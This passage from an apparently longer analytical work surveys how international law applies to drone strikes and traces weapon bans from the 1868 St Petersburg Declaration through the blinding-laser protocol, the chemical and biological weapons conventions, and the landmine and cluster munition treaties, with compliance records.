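The United States armed its Predator surveillance drone in 2001. A 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banned ground-launched cruise missiles, but government lawyers had decided that an armed Predator was not one because it was built to return and land. Whether drones count as missiles remained disputed in export control, but few lawyers claimed that the aircraft itself violated IHL. Philip Alston, a UN investigator and a critic of American strikes, wrote in 2010 that a missile fired from a drone is legally no different from a gun fired by a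 soldier or a helicopter. Critics and defenders could therefore accept the weapon as lawful while disputing the killings.

On 3 November 2002 an American drone killed six men in a car in Yemen, including a suspected organiser of the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*. Sweden's foreign minister called it a summary execution. The same objection would have applied if a sniper had killed them, because it concerned whether the United States could legally use force in Yemen and whether the men were fighters in an armed conflict or criminal suspects.

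A state may use force in another country with that country's consent, which Yemen had secretly given. Without consent, the usual justification is self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The United States, Britain and several allies claim a right to strike armed groups in a country whose government is unwilling or unable to stop them. Mexico and Brazil, among others, have objected that this lets the attacking state decide when it may disregard another country's sovereignty.

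### Imminence and the choice of targets

Many governments accept that a state may act before an attack lands if the attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a diplomatic exchange after British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. A US Justice Department paper leaked in 2013 relaxed this test for senior members of al-Qaeda by not requiring clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Britain adopted a looser test in 2017 that also depends on how likely and how large an attack would be and whether there will be a later chance to stop it.

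Supporters of a looser imminence test argue that a group planning bombings in secret does not give the warning that an army massing at a border does. But if a threat always counts as imminent, the test no longer limits when a state may strike. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani at Baghdad airport. US officials first justified the strike by citing imminent attacks, but their letter to the Security Council relied on earlier attacks and the need to deter more. Agnès Callamard, a UN investigator, concluded that the killing was unlawful.

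Who may be targeted depends on whether there is an armed conflict. During a conflict, forces may attack enemy fighters at any time, and civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC advised in 2009 that a member of an armed group loses civilian protection only if fighting is that person's continuing role. The United States takes a wider view of membership and has carried out "signature strikes" on people whose names it did not know but whose behaviour matched that of militants. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows officials to kill only to stop an imminent threat to life.

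How a conflict is classified therefore matters more than which weapon is used. From September 2025 the US military used drones and other aircraft to attack boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accused of carrying drugs, killing more than 80 people in three months. The Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The UN human rights chief said the strikes violated human rights law.

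Courts have mostly avoided ruling on such questions. Relatives of two men killed in Yemen in 2012 sued Germany because the United States relays drone signals through its base at Ramstein. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in July 2025. It held that Germany would have to act only if there was a serious danger of systematic violations, and found that American criteria for telling fighters from civilians were not clearly indefensible. The lack of a settled rule thus favored the United States, which relied on the wider reading.

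### What the strikes show

In 2016 the Obama administration reported that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By that count, civilians made up between 2% and 5% of the dead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, put civilian deaths for the same period at 380 to 801, about six or seven times as many. The Bureau relied largely on press and field reports from places that few reporters could reach, while the government did not publish the intelligence behind its figures. Different legal definitions may also explain part of the gap, since a wider definition of a fighter lowers the civilian count.

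In 2013 President Obama required "near certainty" that a strike outside active war zones would not kill civilians. This was a policy, like Ford's order on tear gas. President Trump loosened it in 2017, President Biden tightened it in 2022, and Trump loosened it again in 2025.

Other states acquired the weapon meanwhile. In 2010 only the United States, Britain and Israel were known to have used armed drones in combat. By 2020 Pakistan, Iraq, Nigeria, Iran, Turkey, Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates had done so as well, many of them with Chinese or Turkish aircraft or Israeli munitions. Both sides in Ukraine now use small, cheap drones in enormous numbers. UN monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties there in January 2025 than any other weapon. A UN commission concluded that year that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes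 against humanity. The operators could see their victims on live video, so no dispute about imminence or membership explains these killings. (Drones that select their own targets raise separate questions.)

### Why agreement stops at the principle

The CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, a guide for governments that draws on discussions with 46 states, describes general agreement that international law applies to cyber operations but disagreement about how. The same is true of nuclear weapons and drones. States agreed most quickly on drones, which resembled aircraft that every air force already flew. For cyber operations, 14 years passed between the American assessment of 1999 and the first UN report that accepted that international law applies, and another eight passed before the experts named IHL.

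Extending existing law to a new weapon is fast because, as Watts points out, it needs no new consent from states, so they don't have to negotiate. But in a negotiation, governments would also have to decide whether a modem that no longer works counts as damaged, or how soon an attack must be to count as imminent. Until they decide, each state that has the weapon applies its own answers and has little reason to give up that freedom by agreeing to common ones.

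States can support a new treaty without wanting restraint. Russia has called for a binding cyber convention for years while resisting any mention of IHL, and Ukraine and its allies say it has attacked Ukrainian networks during that time. The United States insists that IHL applies, but it opposed even a standing group on international law because it feared that others would use the group to promote new binding obligations. Brazil, Egypt and the Philippines believe states can work out how existing law applies and still negotiate new rules later.

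Agreement that existing law applies to new weapons still has some value. It brought distinction and proportionality into American nuclear planning, and it gives investigators a basis for calling the Kherson attacks crimes. It can also lead to agreement on the details, though slowly even among allies. NATO recognised in 2014 that IHL applies in cyberspace. Twelve years later, five of its members had published no position, and the rest had not agreed on whether the law protects data.

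## Bullets, blinding lasers and poison gas

Governments can agree that existing law covers a weapon and still disagree about what the law requires. A ban on a specific weapon removes much of that disagreement, because a soldier needs to know only whether the weapon fits the treaty's definition. If it does, no military advantage can justify using it. The dispute then shifts to the definition, since engineers can design around one that is too narrow, while one that is too broad bans equipment that armies will not give up.

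### Explosive and expanding bullets

In the 1860s the Russian army had a rifle bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, intended for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 a newer version also exploded in soft targets, including people. An ordinary bullet already disables most soldiers it hits, so the explosion added a great deal of suffering and little military benefit. Russia offered to give up the weapon if others did, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. Russia may also have wanted to keep other armies from adopting the bullet on a large scale.

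The resulting declaration banned explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes, a limit that exempted artillery shells. Nineteen states joined. Finabel (2026), a body for cooperation between European armies, notes that they renounced the weapon only "in case of war among themselves". Britain had insisted on this restriction, which left it free to use explosive bullets in its colonies. The preamble justified the ban on the general ground that a weapon that uselessly aggravates the suffering of disabled men is contrary to the laws of humanity. Watts traces the modern ban on unnecessary suffering to that passage.

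The definition in the 1868 declaration soon proved too narrow. In the 1890s British officers in India complained that the small, hard-jacketed bullets of their new rifles passed through an attacker without stopping him. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet with the lead exposed at the tip, so that it spread on impact and tore a much larger wound. The government told Parliament that the bullet contained no explosive and so complied with the declaration. The drafters had had little reason to mention expansion. Finabel explains that older bullets were typically soft lead, which tended to deform on impact, and that expanding bullets became a separate category only after hard jackets came in.

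The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 closed the gap with a second declaration, which banned bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those with a jacket that leaves part of the core uncovered. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, argued that "savages", unlike European soldiers, kept charging after two or three wounds. Supporters of the ban replied that its language resembled what Britain had approved in 1868. William Crozier, an American delegate, objected that a ban on particular designs would leave manufacturers free to invent others that were just as cruel. He proposed banning any bullet that wounded more than necessary to disable a man. Most delegates kept the specific text. Crozier's version would have covered future designs, but it would have left each army to judge its own bullets.

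Britain voted against the declaration but joined in 1907, partly because using the bullets was damaging its reputation. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that enforcement was weak and that many colonial powers argued the ban applied only to wars among European nations. The United States never joined. Since 2015 its law of war manual has treated expanding bullets as unlawful only if they are designed to cause superfluous injury, and the US Army has bought hollow-point ammunition for its pistols. Most other armies use fully jacketed bullets. Police forces often prefer expanding bullets because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander.

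The 1868 definition also proved too broad. In the First World War, pilots needed explosive and incendiary bullets to bring down airships, a use nobody had foreseen. The draft air rules of 1923 accepted such bullets in air combat, and later practice has narrowed the ban to bullets that explode inside the human body. Armies gave up little by accepting this narrower ban, which helps explain why it has lasted.

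### The protocol on blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some were studying lasers that would burn the retinas of enemy soldiers. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed that a Red Cross conference declare it illegal to use lasers this way. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the few states interested in the weapons opposed the proposal, while most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck, then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, took part in the campaign.

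Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts in lasers, eye medicine, psychology and law. They had to answer the serious objection that a soldier is better off blinded than killed. The experts collected evidence that sudden blindness causes severe depression and that few treatments exist. They disagreed about whether the ban on unnecessary suffering already made blinding illegal, but most thought a specific treaty was advisable. Many officials accepted that armies must spare civilians but had difficulty with the ban's premise that harm to soldiers must also be limited.

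In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure entitled *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. National Red Cross societies, the World Medical Association and veterans' and blind people's organisations joined the campaign. The arms industry unintentionally helped it by developing lasers that governments could no longer dismiss as a distant prospect. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair and advertised in a leaflet that it would injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre.

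The United States dropped its opposition to a ban on blinding lasers in less than nine months. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties of a protocol would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In May Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, published details of the American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in support of a ban. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle laser. The next day it announced that it prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations on a ban. It cancelled the rifle laser on 5 October, and on 13 October the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted the new protocol in Vienna.

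Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The French delegate understood "specifically" as "exclusively", and the British delegate preferred "primarily". Either reading would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates added the American explanation to the article, which says that the ban applies whether blinding is the weapons' only combat function or "one of their combat functions".

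The article also forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. Austria argued for this because a party could otherwise sell them to a state outside the treaty. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification measures, which the conference had no time to negotiate.

Article 2 requires armed forces to take "all feasible precautions", including training their soldiers, to avoid permanently blinding people with the lasers that remain legal. Britain and the United States had resisted a flat ban on blinding with any laser because they feared that a soldier who injured someone with a rangefinder might be charged with a war crime. Article 3 therefore exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exemption does not cover aiming a laser at a soldier who is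 looking through binoculars, because the beam would not damage the binoculars and the blindness would be the direct result of the attack.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight. It equates serious disability with vision below 20/200, meaning the victim cannot see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale measures blurring, such as cataracts cause, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegates kept the figure because no other internationally recognised measure existed, and one delegation said its weapons designers needed a number.

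Lasers that blind temporarily remain lawful. *Laser Dazzler Effects and Applications*, a US military briefing, treats them as outside the ban but adds that each new device may need its own evaluation. Lasers that burn people to death are also lawful if the army using them obeys the general rules. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, criticises this as an anomaly, since the law protects a soldier's eyes but not the soldier's life. Armies would not have accepted a ban that also covered lethal lasers.

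By March 2025, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined the protocol, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). They include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Iran and North Korea are not parties to the CCW. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) conclude in *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law, that the ban binds every state in both civil and international wars.

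No state is known to have used a blinding laser in war since 1995. The best evidence that the ban mattered is that the United States cancelled its rifle laser even though the army had wanted it and a contract was in place. The protocol's text arguably did not require the cancellation, since the army described the laser's main purpose as countering optical equipment. It is doubtful, however, that states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. A CIA document from 1997 reported more than 4,000 eye casualties from Iraqi lasers among Iranian troops in the 1980s, enough to suggest that Iraq had aimed some of them at people. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen, which China denied. The protocol provides no inspectors to investigate such accusations.

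### Whether lasers are a precedent for autonomous weapons

In 2015 campaigners offered the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argued that both weapons offend the public conscience, threaten civilians and would spread quickly to armed groups and repressive governments. In the 1990s the prospect of cheap, widely available blinding lasers helped persuade rich countries that they would be better off if nobody had them. Delegates disagreed then about whether existing law already banned the lasers. India thought it did and Argentina saw a gap, but both supported the protocol. The memorandum concluded that states need not settle what existing law requires before they write a new rule.

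Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have little in common. The paper combined Watts's study with another study of successful bans to draw up twelve conditions that make a ban likely to work. A ban is more likely to work if, for example, the weapon is ineffective, an army has another way to do the same job, the ban is clear and narrow, and others can detect violations. Crootof found that only one of the twelve conditions, pressure from civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

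Autonomous weapons differ sharply from blinding lasers on each of these points. A state that joined the 1995 protocol knew exactly which capability it was giving up, and could still dazzle enemy soldiers or shoot them. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and operate where people could not survive, and some were already in service. States had not agreed on what separated them from older automatic weapons. An inspector might not be able to tell by looking whether a weapon was autonomous.

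Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this objection, and answered that the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons makes a ban more urgent. Urgency is a reason to want a ban, but Crootof's argument is about whether states would accept and comply with one, and Crootof has the better case on that question. However, the twelve conditions come from a few past treaties, and they count most heavily against a ban on all autonomous weapons. A rule on one narrow type could be as clear as the laser protocol. Crootof also accepted that states may regulate weapons they will not prohibit, and supported expert talks on regulation.

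### Gas from 1899 to the 1980s

States have had to work hard to make a ban on poison gas effective, because armies found the weapon useful. At The Hague in 1899 they agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, though nobody had such a shell yet. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American delegate, refused because nobody could yet show that such shells would be needlessly cruel.

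The First World War exposed gaps in the declaration's wording. Germany first tried shells that held both an irritant and shrapnel, so that spreading gas was not their sole object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. A cylinder is not a projectile, so a lawyer could argue that the attack complied with the wording of the declaration, though hardly with the older ban on poison. Britain retaliated with chlorine that September. Both sides later fired millions of gas shells that the declaration clearly prohibited. By the usual estimates, gas injured more than a million people and killed about 90,000.

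The Geneva Protocol of 1925 therefore dropped the reference to projectiles and covered poison gas however an army released it, though states could still make and store it. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations that bound them only towards other parties, and only until an enemy used gas first. For them the Protocol amounted to a promise not to start a gas war against another party, and they kept stocks of gas so that they could retaliate.

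Italy broke the Protocol in 1935–36 when its aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers, although both countries had joined. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas many times in China from 1937. In Europe, by contrast, neither side used gas as a battlefield weapon on any scale in the Second World War, although both had large stocks. Germany even had nerve agents, which the Allies did not. (It also used gas to murder millions of people, mostly Jews, in its extermination camps.)

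Fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than the Protocol does. Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, while Britain, Germany and the United States could. Japan did not use gas in the same way against American troops, although the United States was not then a party to the Protocol. In 1943 an adviser warned Hitler that the Allies might have nerve agents too. That December a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, and the gas killed more than 80 people. The Allies had brought the bombs forward in case they needed to retaliate. Legal and moral objections probably still mattered, because they had discouraged some armies from planning and training for gas. Starting a gas war in 1940 or 1944 would therefore have been difficult as well as dangerous.

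Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988. Both countries were parties to the Protocol, and UN investigators confirmed the attacks during the war. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions for it. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in Iraq, killing several thousand people.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

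The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans the development, production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Parties must not use them "under any circumstances", even in retaliation. The treaty allows no reservations to its articles. By 2025 it had 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition avoids the weakness of the 1899 Hague Declaration. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical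 weapons, and law enforcement.

Chlorine shows how the criterion works. A city may hold tonnes of it to purify drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when a soldier loads it into a bomb to gas a village. The definition names no substances, so it would also cover a nerve agent invented next year and used the same way. The criterion's weakness is that an inspector who finds a tank of chlorine cannot tell what its owner plans to do with it, and has to look for clues such as bomb casings, or more chlorine than the waterworks could use.

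For this reason the Convention adds three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that need particular monitoring. The first covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. The schedules determine what a state must declare and what inspectors check, but they do not limit what the treaty bans.

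Every party must declare any chemical weapons and production plants it has and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch. Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it Russian or American. The original deadline was 2007. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks. Inspectors also visit chemical plants, about 240 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, to check that they are not making weapons. Any party can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection anywhere in another party's territory, but none has ever done so.

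Neither the 1925 Protocol nor the laser protocol provides for inspections. Without them, a government that destroyed its own gas would have had to trust its rivals to do the same.

In March 2018 an attack in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was not on any schedule, but using it as a poison was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. In November 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to the first schedule, which obliged states to declare any they held. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a similar agent, which the OPCW found was still not on the schedules.

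### Violations in Syria and Ukraine

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But Syrian forces went on using chlorine and in 2017 used sarin again. When investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In 2018 the Convention's members voted to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible, and by 2023 its investigators had attributed five attacks to the Syrian air force, including one that killed 43 people in Douma. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never used before.

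The full extent of the deception emerged only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, reported for the Syrian state news agency that the new government has been working with inspectors to destroy weapons Assad never declared. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November, Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, reported the destruction of a first chemical missile. Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years but could not find the hidden weapons while Assad was in power.

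The main accusation in Ukraine is that Russian troops use tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches, which the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. That November the OPCW found the tear gas CS in samples from a Ukrainian trench, but did not say who had used it. A Ukrainian report has since blamed Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) says that the OPCW judged Ukraine's handling of the evidence to meet its standards and that 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated social media post. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, reported that Moscow accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and has asked for OPCW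 experts to visit Russia.

Inspection has therefore worked best at removing stocks that states were willing to give up. Where a government cheated, inspectors produced evidence that others could act on, but they did not stop the attacks. The Convention's members can suspend a violator's rights and refer the case to the Security Council, where Russia can veto any penalty on itself or an ally. In 2023 the members also refused to re-elect Russia to the OPCW's Executive Council.

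### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban the possession of a whole class of weapons. Its general purpose criterion, which negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention later adapted, bars parties from developing, making or holding germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Germ weapons looked easy to give up. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, after officials concluded that they were of little use on the battlefield, so their absence from war since then is weak evidence of the treaty's strength.

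The treaty provides for no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its three depositaries, broke it on a vast scale. It expanded its biological weapons programme in the 1970s until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

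States then spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss a hidden programme while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of germs from a small sample within days, so it does not need to keep a stockpile. But without inspectors, members have little means of testing an accusation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

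## Landmines and cluster munitions

The United States, Russia and China all joined the treaties on blinding lasers and chemical weapons. But in the 1990s a group of mostly small and middle-sized states wrote a complete ban on antipersonnel landmines without waiting for the governments that held the largest stocks, and in 2008 they did the same for cluster munitions. Some campaigners now want to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW and follow that example.

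An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or pulls its tripwire. Armies lay these mines to slow infantry and to stop engineers from removing antitank mines. The rule of distinction already restricted how armies used antipersonnel mines, but a mine that a soldier lays lawfully in front of a trench may kill a farmer twenty years later.

### The amended protocol of 1996

The CCW's 1980 mine protocol had loose rules and did not cover civil wars, even though civil wars had left much of the mine danger in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. The parties began revising the protocol in Vienna in September 1995 and finished in Geneva on 3 May 1996.

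The amended protocol covers civil wars and allows armies to keep using mines under certain conditions. Every antipersonnel mine must contain enough metal for a common detector to find it. Troops who lay mines by hand must either use mines that destroy themselves or fence, mark and guard the minefield. Mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must always have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that disables them. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could therefore comply even if 1,000 were intact after 30 days and ten still worked after 120 days.

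Because the CCW's parties decide by consensus, states that relied on mines could hold out for easier terms. They won the right to postpone the rules on metal content and self-destruction for nine years, and Russia, China and Pakistan did so. The protocol also defines an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off, and campaigners feared that manufacturers would claim their mines had some other primary purpose.

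Critics doubted that armies would meet the conditions in war. A fence protects civilians only while soldiers maintain it, and a retreating army leaves its minefields behind. Self-destruct mechanisms also depend on quality control. According to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, US government auditors found that self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War failed at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported. By the end of the talks, about 40 governments favoured a total ban, as did the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations.

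### The Ottawa process

In October 1996 Canada invited 50 states and 24 observers to Ottawa to discuss strategy. At the close the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. According to the Canadian parliament's library, cited in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), governments cooperated closely with campaign groups, small and middle powers formed a coalition, and they deliberately avoided the UN's disarmament bodies, which work by consensus.

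Austria supplied the draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that had endorsed the aim of a total ban took part with full rights, and they could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block the treaty.

At Oslo, the United States demanded an exception for Korea, where its troops face a large North Korean army, and another for antipersonnel mines that it packs together with anti-tank mines. It also demanded a nine-year delay and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. If the negotiations had required consensus, it would probably have either obtained some of these exceptions or blocked the treaty.

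In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they may not make reservations. The treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine drops the word "primarily". It excludes mines set off by vehicles or detonated by a soldier, so armies kept some alternatives. The treaty has no standing inspectorate. Members report on themselves each year, and researchers for the campaign check those reports and publish their own findings in the annual *Landmine Monitor*.

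### The same route for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill for years, as mines do. In its 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel scattered up to four million bomblets, and the UN estimated that as many as a million failed to explode. That November the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing states to negotiate one separately. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons.

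The negotiators made two concessions to members of NATO. The convention lets states that join it fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions. It also exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Germany, France and Sweden made anti-tank shells of this kind.

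In 2011 the United States backed a rival protocol in the CCW that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. Russia, China and India could have accepted some version of it. About 50 states, most of them members or signatories of the 2008 convention, opposed it because it would have implied that newer models were acceptable. Their argument was good, since newer bomblets fail too. But as a result, the main users of cluster munitions have accepted no treaty limit specifically on using them. A strict treaty among willing states can make those states less ready to accept a weaker one that would include the others.

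### What members did

The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 members, more than four-fifths of the world's states. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Members have made the most progress on stockpiles, with 94 of them destroying more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine broke the treaty by missing their deadlines for destroying stocks, Greece in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists 12 that still made them or had not ruled it out. None of the 12 is a member, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing the mines.

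Clearance has gone more slowly. By 2026, 32 members had cleared all their known minefields, Croatia most recently. But most members that still had land to clear in 2025 had been working on the ten-year obligation for at least twenty years.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty rarely used mines before the war in Ukraine. Yemen admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines in 2011. In 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying mines along their border, which Cambodia denied.

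The cluster convention has a cleaner record but fewer members. Mines Action Canada (2026) counts 112 members and reports that none is confirmed to have used, made or transferred the weapon since joining. Members have destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Many of them gave up little, because they had never relied on the weapon. Britain is better evidence of the convention's effect, because it fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and had given them up by 2013.

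Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which belong to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Eighteen states still produce them or reserve the right to. No producer is a member of the convention, according to Handicap International's German-language *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

The table shows how many people were killed or injured each year, as the two Monitors first reported. The figures for mines include other unexploded ordnance.

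| Year | Mines and unexploded ordnance | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,073 | 360 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 149 |
| 2022 | 4,710 | 1,172 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 219 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |

Recorded mine casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, then rose with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar. These totals are a poor measure of whether treaty members kept their promises, because much of the harm occurs beyond the treaties' reach. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Myanmar and Syria had 1,891 and 1,602 casualties in 2025, together half the world total, and neither has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Armed groups also make their own mines, which caused more casualties in 2024 than factory-made antipersonnel mines did. Ukraine had 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties in 2025,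 and neither Ukraine nor Russia has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### Did outsiders change? The American record

Supporters of both treaties argue that a ban stigmatises a weapon even for governments that refuse to sign. The United States is a good test of this claim because it has about three million antipersonnel mines, has fought several wars since 1997 and publishes its policy.

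American forces scattered 117,634 antipersonnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and the United States suspended exports of the mines the next year. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States made no new mines after that, used them in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024.

Declared American policy on antipersonnel mines changed far more often than American conduct. President Clinton supported a ban but would not give up the mines in Korea. In 2004 President George W. Bush dropped the goal of joining the treaty but promised to phase out mines that do not destroy themselves. In 2014 President Obama ended production and limited use to the Korean Peninsula. President Trump cancelled that limit in 2020, when the White House said it could put troops at a "severe disadvantage". President Biden restored the limit in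 2022. Nobody has reported that American forces laid antipersonnel mines in the two years when Trump's policy allowed it.

This restraint went well beyond what the 1996 protocol, the only mine treaty that bound the United States, required, so the stigma may explain some of it. In Human Rights Watch's *US* (2009), one of the group's directors said that renewed American use had become "almost inconceivable". But the United States was mostly attacking weaker enemies in those years, so it had little need for mines to hold ground, and its commanders worried that scattered mines would slow their own troops.

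Mines mattered in the war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration, which had presented itself as close to the treaty, gave antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that had promised not to acquire any. A year later, a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the second Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, withdrew Biden's policy, removed geographic limits and let regional commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies and other exceptional circumstances. The memorandum also ordered a review to produce a permanent policy.

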